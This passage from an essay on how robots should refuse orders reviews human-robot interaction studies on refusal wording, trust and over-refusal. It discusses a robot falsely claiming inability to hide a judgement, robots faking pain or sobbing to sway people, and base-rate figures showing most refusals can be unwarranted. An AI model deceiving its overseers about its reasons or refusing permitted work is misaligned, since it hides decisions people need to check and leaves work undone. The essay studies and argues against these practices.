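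However, a well-chosen reason may not increase trust much. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* reports experiments in which a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour as, for example, good, logical or normal. The choice of explanation had no significant effect when people saw the robot on video. When the robot was in the room, people held it less responsible for some behaviour if it appealed to what is normal, but their trust did not change significantly.

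Han, Phillips and Yanco (2021), in *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, seem to disagree with Hanson and colleagues about which reason comes first. They showed 366 people a video of a robot that someone had asked to hand over a cup slightly out of reach. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly reached towards it. In half the versions it also shook its head. In every version, participants thought the robot should explain itself, and the main conclusions held when the researchers repeated the study 15 months later.

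Hanson and colleagues cite this work as prioritizing reasons for failure over reasons for disobedience, and suggest that such a ranking may not match what users want. But handing someone a cup is harmless, so the robot asked to do that could not give wrongness as a reason for refusing. The robot told to throw coffee could cite both inability and wrongness. People in both experiments may have wanted the decisive reason, which was the robot's short reach for the cup and the harm to Gabbie for the coffee.

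The researchers meant the robot's headshake to show that it couldn't reach the cup, but participants took it for disobedience. People can therefore mistake an inability for a judgement, as well as the reverse, so a robot that can't do something should say so in words.

### The case against a false excuse

The experiments so far involve reasons that are true. A robot could also be able to do a task, refuse it because of a judgement, and blame an inability. The argument against this runs as follows:

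1. People decide what to do about a refusal partly on the basis of the reason they hear.
2. After an inability reason, the sensible responses are to repair the robot, to give the task to another robot or a person, or to rephrase the request so that it is easier.
3. These responses leave the danger or the rule that led the robot to refuse in place, so the task may go ahead by another route with the objection unanswered.
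4. People who don't know that a robot made a judgement cannot check it, correct it or overrule it.
5. The people responsible for a robot ought to be able to do those things.

Therefore, a robot that refuses because of a judgement should not give inability as its reason.

There is some evidence of how people respond to a robot's inability. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020) analysed why participants in the cup experiment wanted an explanation. Of the 372 people counted, 98 said the failure did not meet their expectations, and 82 wanted to confirm that the robot was capable of the task and would do it correctly. Another 43 wanted to fix the robot or get it fixed, and 21 wanted to correct their own request so that the robot could carry it out. Those who wanted to repair the robot or rephrase the request were a minority, and they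 were only stating wishes after watching a video, but they thought of these responses without prompting.

Suppose a warehouse worker tells a robot to take a drum of solvent to an empty bay. The robot can carry the drum, but the bay is beside the battery chargers, where a site rule bans flammable liquids. The robot says, "My gripper can't hold that drum."

The worker might report the gripper as faulty, and a technician would then spend an hour testing a part that works. He might take the drum to the bay himself with a hand truck, or send a second robot that doesn't have the rule. Either way, the solvent still ends up beside the chargers. He might also ask the robot to take a smaller drum, and it would then have to invent another excuse or carry the solvent to the bay.

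The supervisor reads the log at the end of the shift and finds a gripper fault. If the robot was right about the bay, she has missed a warning that her staff are storing solvent in a dangerous place, a problem that a sign on the wall might have solved. If the robot was wrong, perhaps because someone moved the chargers to another building last week, she has missed a mistake she could have corrected in a minute. The robot will keep refusing to use a safe bay, and the log will show more and more false gripper faults, which make real ones harder to find.

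The robot could have said, "I can carry this drum, but not to that bay, because it's next to the battery chargers." The worker could then choose another bay, point out that the chargers have gone, or ask the supervisor. He may still ignore the objection and fetch the hand truck, but he then knows that he is breaking a safety rule, and his supervisor can see the real problem in the log.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people will act on what the robot says. A worker who knows the site may guess that the robot is using its gripper as an excuse, and the false reason then does less harm because he doesn't believe it. But a new colleague beside him may believe it.

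### Why a designer might still want the excuse

A robot in a noisy warehouse should keep its refusals short, but a true reason can be as short as a false one. "Not there, chargers" is as quick to say as "I can't". Brevity does limit how many reasons the robot can give. If it has time for only one, the参permissibility reason is the better choice on the evidence from Hanson and colleagues, whose participants clearly preferred it, although they were choosing at leisure.

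One participant thought that if the robot added that the task was impossible, the person "would cease insisting". This may well be true, and it may be why some people gave up on the tower of cans. But a false claim of inability stops everyone from insisting, including the supervisor who knows that the chargers have gone. It also stops harmless requests. If the robot says it can't grip drums, nobody will ask it to take one to a safe bay. And a person determined to put the solvent where the robot refused to put it can do so without the robot.

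The case for claiming inability as a deterrent is stronger if the person giving the order means harm. If the robot tells a thief that it could open the storeroom but won't, the thief may try to force the robot to open it or tamper with its software. But the robot can refuse without explaining what it could do, and then alert the supervisor. Withholding the reason tells the thief little and, unlike a false reason, doesn't mislead anyone who later relies on the robot's account. Some AI developers make a similar distinction in their rules for how a model may refuse. Only an emergency would justify lying to the thief, and the robot should still not repeat the lie in the log that the supervisor reads.

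People often say that they can't do something to avoid criticising whoever asked. A robot that says "My gripper can't hold that" spares the worker from hearing, perhaps in front of colleagues, that he was about to break a safety rule. The robot's makers might also prefer that a refusal look like a mechanical limit, to avoid an argument about whether their machine should have opinions. But a robot can spare people's feelings by choosing its words carefully, without inventing a fault.

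The excuse might also protect the robot's reputation. In *Trust Violations Due to Error or Choice* (2025), people worked with a human or robot partner and encountered a hazard. The partner then said either that it had failed to detect the hazard or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Blaming an error restored trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while admitting to a choice restored trust only in its ability. A designer who wanted workers to like the robot could conclude that it should always claim a fault.

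That conclusion doesn't follow for most refusals. The partner in the experiment had chosen to expose someone to danger, whereas the robot with the solvent chose to avoid it, and people may forgive a cautious choice more readily than a reckless one. Even if the excuse restores trust, that trust is not calibrated, because the worker trusts the robot's intentions without knowing what it decided.

### When people find out

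People might also discover that the robot's excuse is false. In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception, in which a robot misleads people about the outside world, hides a capacity or internal state it has, or appears to have one it lacks. A false claim of inability would hide an ability, and could also involve pretending to have a fault.

In *Human Perceptions of Social Robot Deception Behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested reactions to these kinds of deception by giving each of 498 people one of three written stories. In one, a robot caregiver lies to a woman about her dead husband to spare her feelings. In another, a robot housekeeper secretly records people in a rented home. In the third, a robot moving heavy objects expresses pain it can't feel. According to The Debrief's *Robotic Deception Researcher Investigates How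 Humans Handle Being Lied To By AI*, the robot's complaint leads a person to have someone else take its place.

On a scale from −100 to +100, average approval was +23 for the caregiver's lie, −39 for the false pain and −75 for the secret recording, which people also rated as the most deceptive of the three. The secret recording involves a robot hiding what it can do, but covert filming is also objectionable for reasons unrelated to refusing work. The false pain, which people disapproved of less strongly, is much closer to the gripper excuse because the robot pretends to have a limitation and another worker takes over.

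The stories also differed in whom people held responsible. Only 20 per cent of those who read about the recording thought that the robot alone was being deceptive, and most of the others named the owner or manager of the property. Of those who read about the false pain, 75 per cent thought that nobody besides the robot was being deceptive. It is therefore hard to predict whether warehouse staff who discovered the gripper excuse would blame the robot or the company that runs it. They might suspect the company if the excuse benefited it, for instance by keeping safety objections out of the log.

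None of these stories involves a robot that refuses an order by falsely claiming it can't carry it out. In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, a study of AI teammates, trust increased when the AI explained why it had disobeyed an order, but fell when it explained why it had lied. If the same holds for robots, a robot can regain trust after an open refusal by giving its reasons, but may lose more trust by explaining why it falsely claimed its gripper was broken.

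An excuse can also fail before anyone proves it false. Vonasch, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, reports an experiment in which a human or a robot offered people a cookie and two dollars, explaining that it had eaten cookies with friends. This explanation was implausible from a robot, and people imagined more hidden risks and bad intentions, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often. A worker who saw a robot carry an identical drum an hour ago has similar reason to doubt its excuse, and may start to wonder what else is wrong with the robot.

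### Implying an ability the robot lacks

A robot that gives only a permissibility reason can also mislead people, by implying that it is able to do the task. Suppose a supervisor asks a robot to lift a pallet across an aisle where people are working. The robot says, "I won't lift loads over people." This is true, but the pallet is also too heavy for it. The supervisor sends six people on an early break and closes the aisle, then learns that the robot can't lift the pallet. If the robot can't detect that the pallet is too heavy, it may even try to lift it and drop it.

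*User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), in which people and a robot fill a shelf together, notes that failures can repeat when people are unfamiliar with a robot's abilities. *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (2023) similarly argues that people understand a robot better when it explains why it can't do something.

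Failing to mention an inability still seems less serious than giving a false excuse. The robot told the truth about its objection, and the supervisor discovers the inability as soon as she removes that objection. A false claim of inability can go unnoticed for months, because nobody has a reason to test a gripper they believe is broken. The exception is an emergency in which people rely on an ability the robot lacks, because they discover the problem too late to make other plans.

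The two cases suggest that a robot should mention an inability as well as its objection if the listener might remove the objection, as the supervisor did by clearing the aisle, or might soon rely on the ability for something else. Neither condition applies to the person who wants coffee thrown at Gabbie, unless he is also likely to ask the robot to throw away the cup. The coffee experiment cannot test this rule, because it varied how wrong and how difficult the commands were, and nobody could have made throwing coffee at her acceptable.

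To follow the rule, a robot has to keep checking its own limits after it finds a safety objection. The Nao's software does not do this. A warehouse robot that had compared the pallet's weight with its limit could tell the supervisor, "I won't lift that over people, and it's too heavy for me anyway," before she sends anyone on a break.

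## Experiments on how firmly a robot should refuse

A robot with a good reason to refuse can still phrase its refusal too weakly or too strongly. "Are you sure about that?" and "You shouldn't ask me that!" may be based on the same site rule, but a worker will take them very differently. Researchers who study this mostly use the idea of *face* from Brown and Levinson's 1987 politeness theory. Face is the public image a person wants to maintain. It has a positive side, the wish to be approved of, and a negative side, the wish to be left free to act.

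A refusal on moral grounds damages the person's positive face because it expresses disapproval of what they wanted. It can also look like an attempt to control them, which damages their negative face. Wen and Williams (2022) make this second point about calling out wrongdoing in general in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*.

*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) cites a study of refusals between people. When the person refusing was clearly unwilling, admitting to more ability was associated with less threat to the other person's positive face. "I can't" may therefore not be the politer answer, even though it expresses no disapproval. Jackson and colleagues think it unclear whether this applies to robots, because a designer may have made a robot unable to act unethically, which makes its unwillingness hard to distinguish from its inability.

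### A hint and a wallet

Jackson and colleagues tested whether the firmness of a robot's reply should match the seriousness of the request. They showed 58 Americans, recruited online, videos of a Pepper robot teaching two students the game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot replies with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or with a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant watched all four combinations of request and reply and rated them on scales from 0 to 100, with 50 on the harshness scale meaning just right.

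Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint. The Bayes factor, which measures the strength of evidence by comparing how well the data fit two rival hypotheses, was almost 89,000. The rebuke about the hint was also the only reply that clearly made people like the robot less. Participants rated the robot as too polite when it merely questioned the request about the wallet, but the evidence for this was weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.7, and they did not like the robot any less for it.

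Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot should err on the side of the milder reply. That makes sense if the aim is to be liked, but the people who rated the robot had no money at stake, and the absent student might well have preferred the rebuke. They also worry that an overly polite robot could seem to approve of the request. There was no sign of that in this experiment, where people's views on whether the robot should comply depended on the request and hardly at all on the reply.

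A bigger difficulty is that the mild reply isn't really a refusal. The student could answer, "Yes, I'm sure," and the robot would still have to decide whether to comply. "I won't look in her wallet" would have been clear without scolding anyone, but the experiment did not include such a reply. The measures may also need improvement, since participants found the robot both too polite and too direct before anyone had asked it to do anything wrong.

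### Whose refusals people accept

The choice of robot may have affected these results. Jackson (2022), in *Agency and Influence*, describes Pepper's shape as implicitly feminine, with a narrow waist and a skirt-like lower half. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, used a Nao for a later set of videos and considered its shape less clearly gendered. They compared male and female versions of both the robot and the person giving the order.

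Jackson, Williams and Smith explain that gender strongly affects how polite people expect one another to be, and that people readily assign a gender to robots. Their results suggest that people may take a refusal better from a male robot than from a female one, and better when a man gave the order than when a woman did. People may also think better of a robot whose gender matches their own or that of the person it is talking to.

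A company could use these findings to give its robots male voices, or to make the female-sounding ones more apologetic. Either choice would build a stereotype into the robots, and an apologetic robot might also understate a danger. Matching the robot's gender to the listener's isn't practical in a shared workspace, where several people may hear the same refusal. It seems better to base the wording on the possible harm, and to test it with different voices to see whether people take some voices less seriously.

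### A formula for proportion

Wen and Williams propose a way to calculate how strongly a robot should respond to a violation. Each possible reply gets a score, which adds up its moral benefits and subtracts its social costs. In slightly simplified notation:

score = Σ (|a − bᵢ| − |a − c|) − Σ (wᵢ × f)

Here a is how serious the violation actually is, bᵢ is how serious observer i believes it to be, and c is how serious the reply makes it sound. The first sum measures how far the reply corrects each observer's mistake. In the second sum, f is the threat to the violator's face, and wᵢ is how much the violator's image in front of observer i matters. Σ means the sum over all observers, including the violator.

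Suppose a worker tells a robot to take a pair of gloves from a colleague's locker without asking her, while another colleague listens. The numbers in this example are invented. On a scale from 0 to 10, the actual seriousness of taking the gloves is 6. The worker thinks it is 2, and the listener thinks it is 5. The worker's image in front of the listener has a weight of 1, and his self-image has a weight of 0.

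| Reply | Seriousness conveyed | Face threat | Moral part | Social part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Firm | 6 | 3 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Harsh | 9 | 6 | −1 | −6 | −7 |

The firm reply brings the worker four points closer to the truth and the listener one point closer. The mild reply brings the worker one point closer but moves the listener two points further away. Wen and Williams suggest an additional penalty for making a violation sound more or less serious than it is, which could be larger for a teacher robot than for a tour guide. In this example, the penalty would increase the firm reply's advantage.

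Suppose a second colleague joins them who already rates the violation at 6. She has nothing to learn from the firm reply, but the worker also loses face in front of her, so the reply's score drops from 2 to −1. It still beats the other two replies. But if the robot could decline without comment and score zero, her arrival would make that the highest-scoring option.

Wen and Williams themselves call the model naive, partly because it adds up face threat person by person, although losing face in front of 112 people is probably not much worse than losing it in front of 102. It also treats all observers alike. The owner of the gloves might be glad that the robot spoke up, or might resent it for taking away her chance to defend herself. Finally, the model treats every loss of face as harmful, although some embarrassment may help people learn. Wen and Williams are wary of simply adding this benefit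 to the model, because a robot might then look for opportunities to shame people in public.

The formula has two further weaknesses. It assumes that everyone who hears the robot adopts its view of how serious the violation is, which seems optimistic for a worker the robot has just refused. It also adds moral and social points together without specifying how to weigh one against the other. If every face threat in the example were three times as large, the mild and firm replies would tie, and if it were any larger, the mild one would win. The formula is still useful for identifying the judgments a designer has to make.

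### Citing a rule or a role

In *Towards A Role Ethics Approach to Command Rejection*, Wen, Jackson and colleagues compared refusals that cite a rule with refusals that cite the robot's role. The role-based refusals draw on Confucian ethics, in which people's duties come from their roles and relationships. The researchers expected these refusals to make listeners reflect more, because someone who hears that a good instructor wouldn't do something has to work out why.

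In one experiment, 128 people in the United States watched videos of a robot instructor responding to a request that would amount to cheating. The robot replied with a question, a refusal or a rebuke, and each type of reply had one version that appealed to a rule and another that appealed to the instructor's role. The rule-based refusal was "That would be cheating and cheating is wrong. I won't tell you," and the role-based refusal was "A good instructor wouldn't do that. I won't tell you."

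Both approaches increased participants' mindfulness, meaning their awareness of the moment and their own reactions, but the rule-based replies increased it more. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that Americans may be more used to moral rules, or that the questionnaire measured the strong feelings a direct accusation provokes. The two approaches were equally effective at building trust and making compliance seem less permissible. The role-based robot seemed somewhat better at its job, though the researchers caution that they had no control group. They call all these results preliminary.

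In a workplace, rule-based wording has an advantage that the experiment did not measure, because workers can learn from it what the problem is. A role-based refusal such as "A good warehouse robot wouldn't do that" gives the worker no idea whether the problem is danger, property or somebody's privacy, so he can't fix it or dispute it. He might even think he lacks the authority to make the request and go to find a supervisor. A role is more informative when it is the actual source of the duty, as when a robot assigned to one ward declines to leave it.

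Both of the refusals say "I won't", which also avoids the ambiguity of "I can't".

### Questions that sound like consent

A robot can seem to agree to an unethical command before it has decided whether to obey. Many robots ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity. If someone orders such a robot to punch "the student" and there are two students in the room, it asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. When the person says Alice, the robot refuses because punching her is forbidden, but it has still not ruled out punching Bob.

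Jackson explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people in a conversation expect one another to ask only for relevant, necessary information. A robot that would refuse whatever the answer has no need to ask. When it does ask, listeners therefore assume that it is willing to carry out at least one version of the order.

Two experiments in Jackson's thesis support this, and they supplied the preliminary evidence that Briggs and colleagues cited when they warned about clarifying questions. In the first, 60 people read about a robot beside two important laboratory computers. Some read that they had told the robot to destroy "the computer" and that it asked whether they meant the one on the left or the right. The others read the same exchange about inspecting a computer. In the second, 58 people watched videos of someone telling the robot Pepper to knock over or inspect a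 computer.

After the destructive version, participants considered the damage more permissible than they had before, and they also thought the robot considered it more permissible. In the video experiment, both increases were about one standard deviation larger than in the group that saw the harmless exchange, a large effect. But the two groups also heard different commands, and Jackson acknowledges that the command could have changed people's minds. A person who politely asks a robot to knock over a computer may have a good reason, such as that the computer is already broken.

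In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), 80 people watched a video of a man who arrives first at the office, decides he deserves a bonus and tells a Pepper robot to steal the cash box. One group saw the robot ask whether he meant the green box or the red one. The other group saw it say that it could not steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible and were much less likely to think the robot would approve of it. They also rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate. Since both groups heard the same order, the robot's reply must have caused these differences. The experiment doesn't show whether the question weakened people's objection to stealing or the refusal strengthened it, because nobody rated the theft beforehand.

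The refusal came from an algorithm that Jackson and Williams added to DIARC, the software framework behind the Nao on the desk. When an order is ambiguous, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It lists every possible meaning of the order.
2. It simulates carrying out each one in a temporary copy of the robot's knowledge of the world.
3. It sorts the meanings into those that are feasible and permitted and those that are not, and stores the reasons why the latter failed.
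4. If several acceptable meanings remain, the robot asks which of them the person intended, without mentioning the others.
5. If only one remains, the robot says that it assumes this is what the person meant, and starts.
6. If none remains, the robot explains what is wrong with each.

In a demonstration with a simulated robot, a person asks for "the vase" when there is a plastic vase and a fragile one that the robot must not fetch. The robot says it assumes the person wants the plastic one, explains that fetching the fragile one is forbidden, and sets off to get the plastic one.

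Starting without confirmation saves time, but the robot will bring the wrong vase if the person meant a third one that it can't see. Jackson and Williams accept this risk for harmless errands and suggest that the robot wait for confirmation when a mistake would have serious consequences. A warehouse robot choosing between two similar drums of chemicals should probably wait. The algorithm also works poorly for an order like "Take the thing to the place", which could have thousands of meanings, too many to simulate or list aloud. The robot could say that it doesn't know what "the thing" and "the place" refer to, which avoids implying that it is willing to do anything in particular.

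The algorithm still has the robot say "cannot" both when it is unable to do a task and when the task is forbidden. The robot then gives a reason, which makes the difference clear if the listener waits to hear it.

### A robot that pleads for its tower

Participants in the experiments on politeness, roles and clarifying questions watched videos or read a text instead of dealing with a robot in person. Jackson and Williams explain that it would have been unethical to require participants to ask a robot for something they believed to be immoral. The results therefore show how onlookers judge a robot's reply, but provide little evidence about what the person who gave the order would do next.

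In the drink-can tower experiments, people were in the room with the robot and gave the orders themselves. Briggs and Scheutz (2012), in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, told students at Tufts University to have a Nao knock down a blue, a red and a yellow tower. At least one tower had to fall, and knocking down more cans was better. Beforehand, each student saw the Nao place the last can on the red tower, raise its arms and say it was very proud of the tower.

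For half of the 20 students in the first experiment, the robot obeyed every order. For the other half, it protested when told to knock down the red tower. After the first order, it said, "Look, I just built the red tower!" After the second, it said it had worked really hard on the tower. After the third, it said "Please, no!", knelt and made sobbing noises. If the student gave the order a fourth time, the robot walked slowly to the tower with its head down and knocked it over.

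All ten students whose robot obeyed had it knock down the red tower, while four of the ten whose robot protested left the tower standing. The difference is barely statistically significant on the one-sided test that Briggs and Scheutz used, and would not be significant on a two-sided test. Eight of the ten students who heard protests put the order off by sending the robot to another tower, and the other two had no other tower left. In a second experiment, the robot was set to protest for all 13 students. Eight left the red tower standing, but one of them never tried to knock it down and so never heard the protest. Across both experiments, 11 of the 22 people who heard the robot protest left the red tower standing.

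The protests made people uncomfortable. On a nine-point scale, students in the first experiment rated their comfort in ordering the destruction of the red tower at 5.0 if the robot protested and 8.5 if it didn't. But discomfort did not predict who would stop. In the second experiment, the students who insisted were more inclined to believe that someone was controlling the robot remotely. Briggs and Scheutz suggest that people ignore a protest if they think there is a person behind it. The students answered this question afterwards, however, so some may have decided that the robot was a puppet because they had just made it cry. (They were right about the remote control.)

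One student tried to bargain with the robot by ordering it to knock down the tower and then rebuild it. This student, at least, seems to have taken the protest as an objection rather than a sign that the robot could not do the task.

Follow-up studies looked at what made the protests work. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared a small humanoid robot with one that did not look human, and initially found no significant difference in how people behaved. *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, 2015) examined whether people responded to the voice or to the content of the objection, and reported evidence that a protest in words can be useful even if it isn't spoken. If so, a robot in a noisy warehouse could show its objection on a screen.

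### Should robots steer people's morals at work?

Many of these researchers want robots to influence people's norms as well as refuse tasks. Jackson and colleagues hope that a well-phrased refusal will reinforce good norms among the people who hear it, and Wen and Williams's formula rewards a robot for correcting the views of bystanders. An obvious objection is that workers didn't ask for moral guidance from robots. The company chooses the robot's norms, and a worker who disagrees with them can't argue with the robot about them. Wen and Williams share some of this concern. They warn against robots that police norms or become tools of surveillance, and they suggest involving communities in choosing the norms their robots follow.

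The tower experiments strengthen the objection. Knocking down the cans wasn't wrong, and the instructions encouraged it. Yet half of the people who heard the protest gave up the task because a robot claimed to be proud of its work. One student joked about being "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation" than expected. A company could just as easily make a robot sob when a worker takes a break, and Briggs and Scheutz themselves warn that nothing in principle prevents such misuse.

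They also have a good argument for some persuasion. A robot that only refuses may not prevent the harm, because the person can do the task another way or override the refusal. An objection at least gives the person a reason to reconsider. Robots also can't avoid influencing people, as the question about the cash boxes suggests, so a designer who ignores this influence may end up with a robot that makes theft seem more acceptable.

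How the robot persuades people therefore matters more than whether it does. A worker can check a statement such as "That bay is next to the battery chargers" and answer it if the chargers have gone. Sobbing works whether or not there is a good reason behind it, and gives the worker nothing to check. A rebuke falls in between, because it may contain a true reason but also criticises the person. Participants thought a rebuke was about right for someone who wanted to look in another student's wallet. Most disputed orders in a warehouse are probably closer to the request for a hint, and in those cases a robot can state the problem without criticising the person who asked.

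## A warehouse robot that will not block an emergency exit: refusal and trust

Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, tested the prediction that people trust a robot more if it refuses an order for a good reason than if it always obeys. A designer who agrees that robots should refuse honestly and tactfully might still worry that the opposite is true, and that any refusal will reduce people's trust.

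The researchers were interested in cases where the robot knows something the person doesn't, and the person would not have given the order if they had known it. Earlier research on trust in disobedient machines mostly used moral dilemmas, in which people disagree about what the robot should do. Almost everyone agrees that an emergency exit should stay clear, so the robot's refusal is relatively easy to justify here.

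### Two robots and one blocked exit

Participants read about two warehouse robots, ALPHA-25 and BRAVO-11, that a remote worker is testing in a mock reorganisation of the warehouse. The worker first tells each robot to put a pallet in an empty, unused area, and both say "Okay" and do it. The worker then tells each to put another pallet to the right of a certain stack, a spot that happens to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot says "Okay" and blocks the exit. The other replies, "Sorry, I can't do that because I would be violating safety regulations", names the blocked exit as the violation, and doesn't put the pallet there.

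Sixty unpaid volunteers from two US naval centres took part online, and the analysis covers the 55 who passed at least three of four attention checks. Each participant rated both robots on three questionnaires:

- The *Multi-Dimensional Model of Trust* asks how well 20 attributes fit the robot, from 0 to 5. Attributes to do with reliability and competence make up performance trust, and those to do with ethics, transparency and benevolence make up moral trust.
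- The *Reliance Intention Scale* asks how far people agree, from 1 to 7, with ten statements about depending on the robot.
- The short *Trust Perception Scale* asks what percentage of the time each of 14 descriptions fits the robot, in steps of ten points.

A separate question asked simply how trustworthy each robot was.

| Measure | Refusing robot | Obedient robot |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust (0 to 5) | 4.27 | 3.62 |
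| Moral trust (0 to 5) | 4.26 | 3.46 |
| Reliance intention (1 to 7) | 4.38 | 2.86 |
| Trust perception (11 steps) | 9.63 | 8.63 |
| "Trustworthy" (0 to 5) | 3.75 | 2.84 |

The refusing robot scored higher on every measure, and all the differences were statistically significant. The difference in reliance intention was large, at almost one standard deviation. But the midpoint of that scale is 4, so on average people were only slightly willing to rely on the refusing robot and fairly unwilling to rely on the obedient one.

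The obedient robot did everything the worker asked, yet participants rated it 1.10 points lower on competence than the robot that refused. They apparently counted noticing the exit as part of the job. The two robots differed by only 0.15 points on reliability, the other half of performance trust.

### What did not improve

Participants rated the refusing robot as less predictable, by 0.76 of a step, or about eight percentage points. Briggs and Wasylyshyn call this a predictability penalty but report no significance test. Individual answers varied so much (standard deviation 3.94) that a gap this size could easily be due to chance in a sample of 55. The gap still deserves some weight because Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Trusting a Disobedient Robot*, found a similar penalty in an earlier study, which this one was designed to replicate.

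A penalty would make sense, because a worker can predict what an obedient robot will do from the order alone, but to predict what a refusing robot will do, the worker must also know its rules and what its sensors have detected. This matters in a shared workspace, where people plan their movements around the robot's. However, someone who knows the rules might find the refusing robot easier to predict in one respect, because it will never leave pallets in front of an exit. If so, a reason that names the rule should reduce the penalty over time. Unlike "I can't do that", the explanation "it would block an emergency exit" lets a worker guess what the robot will do at the next exit.

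Although people trusted the refusing robot more, they wanted a way to monitor it just as much as the obedient one, with a difference of 0.02 of a point on that item. Their reasons may have differed, since an obedient robot might block an exit and a refusing one might be wrong to refuse.

### Was it the refusal or the information?

The information the refusing robot gave may have raised participants' trust at least as much as its justified refusal. That robot told the worker about the exit, while the obedient robot said only "Okay". Among the 14 descriptions on the Trust Perception Scale, the refusing robot had its largest lead on "Provides appropriate information", at 4.16 steps. It also led on "Provides feedback", by 2.69.

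Three more robots would help separate these explanations. One would refuse with a bare "I can't do that". Another would say, "Okay, but that will block an emergency exit," and put the pallet there. A third would refuse with a false excuse, such as being unable to reach the spot. If the robot that warns and then obeys scored almost as well as the one that refuses, the information would explain most of the effect. But it might score worse than the silent robot, because it would block the exit knowingly, while a charitable reader could assume the silent robot hadn't noticed. The robot with the false excuse would show whether people value the safety reason or only that the exit stays clear.

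There are other reasons for caution. Participants compared the robots side by side, and only the exit set them apart, so it was fairly obvious which robot was meant to look better. Nobody in the story needed the pallet in that spot, so refusing had no downside. All the volunteers worked for naval organisations and may care more about safety regulations than most people do. Briggs and Wasylyshyn point out that they used a single written scenario and measured opinions instead of decisions to rely on a robot. They also did not measure how trust in one robot changes over time.

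The most important limitation is that participants saw only one refusal, and it was correct. Trust in a robot that refuses only when it should is well calibrated. A real robot will sometimes refuse for no good reason, and the experiment can't show how much trust would remain after that. Briggs and Wasylyshyn suggest that trust in a perfectly judicious robot may sit on a "precarious peak".

### When most refusals are wrong

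Even a robot with good judgement can be wrong in most of its refusals if hazardous commands are rare. For example, a warehouse robot might receive 1,000 commands, of which 20 are hazardous. If it refuses 90 per cent of the hazardous commands and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the rest, it makes 18 justified refusals and 49 unwarranted ones, so only about 27 per cent of its refusals are justified.

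In general:

share of refusals that are justified = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × w)

h is the share of commands that are hazardous, c is the share of hazardous commands the robot refuses, and w is the share of non-hazardous commands it wrongly refuses. In the example this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049).

Reducing unwarranted refusals from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the justified share of refusals to about 65 per cent. Spotting all 20 hazards would raise it only to 29 per cent, because the robot would still make 49 unwarranted refusals.

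The formula also shows that laboratory tests can overstate how often a robot's refusals are justified, because they tend to include many hazardous commands. If half of the 1,000 commands were hazardous, the same robot would make 450 justified refusals and 25 unwarranted ones. About 95 per cent of its refusals would then be justified, compared with 27 per cent in the warehouse.

Workers won't do this calculation, but they will notice that the robot is usually wrong when it refuses. The outcome depends on how they respond. In the table, workers can override any refusal. The numbers for workers who check the robot's reason are invented. These workers recognise 40 of the 49 mistaken objections and wrongly dismiss one of the 18 sound ones.

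| What workers do after a refusal | Hazardous commands carried out | Other commands left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every refusal | 2 | 49 |
| Override every refusal | 20 | 0 |
| Override two in three, at random | 14 | about 16 |
| Check the stated reason | 3 | 9 |

If workers override every refusal, all 20 hazardous commands go ahead, as they would with an obedient robot, and the workers have also argued with the robot 67 times for no benefit. Overriding some refusals at random is little better, because a worker who can't tell a good refusal from a bad one will override the same proportion of each.

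### Reasons that a worker can check

A worker who hears only "That's unsafe" must judge the refusal mostly by the robot's record, which suggests that the refusal is probably wrong. If the robot says, "That would block the emergency exit to the right of stack 5A," the worker can check. A working exit there justifies the refusal, however many times the robot has been wrong that week. The worker can justifiably override the refusal if builders have bricked up the door.

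The worker in the experiment's story was remote and couldn't see the door, so a robot in that position could send a photograph of it with its refusal. Some reasons, such as a gas reading or a person behind a stack of pallets, are hard to check even on the spot. A worker in a hurry also has a motive to dismiss the robot's reason, and may not know that the night shift uses a door that looks abandoned during the day. In those cases, it would be better to ask a colleague or supervisor than to let the worker decide alone.

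Specific reasons can also reduce mistakes. Suppose that 30 of the 49 unwarranted refusals involve the bricked-up door, which is still on the robot's map as an exit. If the log records the reason each time, a supervisor can see the pattern and correct the map. That leaves 37 refusals, of which 18, or 49 per cent, are justified. If the log said only "unsafe" for all 67 refusals, she could not see from it that 30 had the same cause.

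Checking takes time, and 67 checks in 1,000 commands could be a nuisance. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### What an unwarranted refusal costs

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a program of the same name that decides whether a robot run by a language model should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Derner assigns a penalty of 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear and harmless one, and 1 for asking a needless question about it. The penalties are based on preference, not measurement, so the robot's operator can change them.

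With these penalties, the obedient robot in the warehouse example totals 400 because it carries out 20 hazardous commands. If workers accept every refusal, the refusing robot totals 236, of which 40 comes from the two hazards it misses and 196 from its 49 unwarranted refusals. It does better than the obedient robot even though most of its refusals are wrong. If workers check its reasons instead, its total falls to 163, even if each of the 67 checks carries the same penalty as a needless question.

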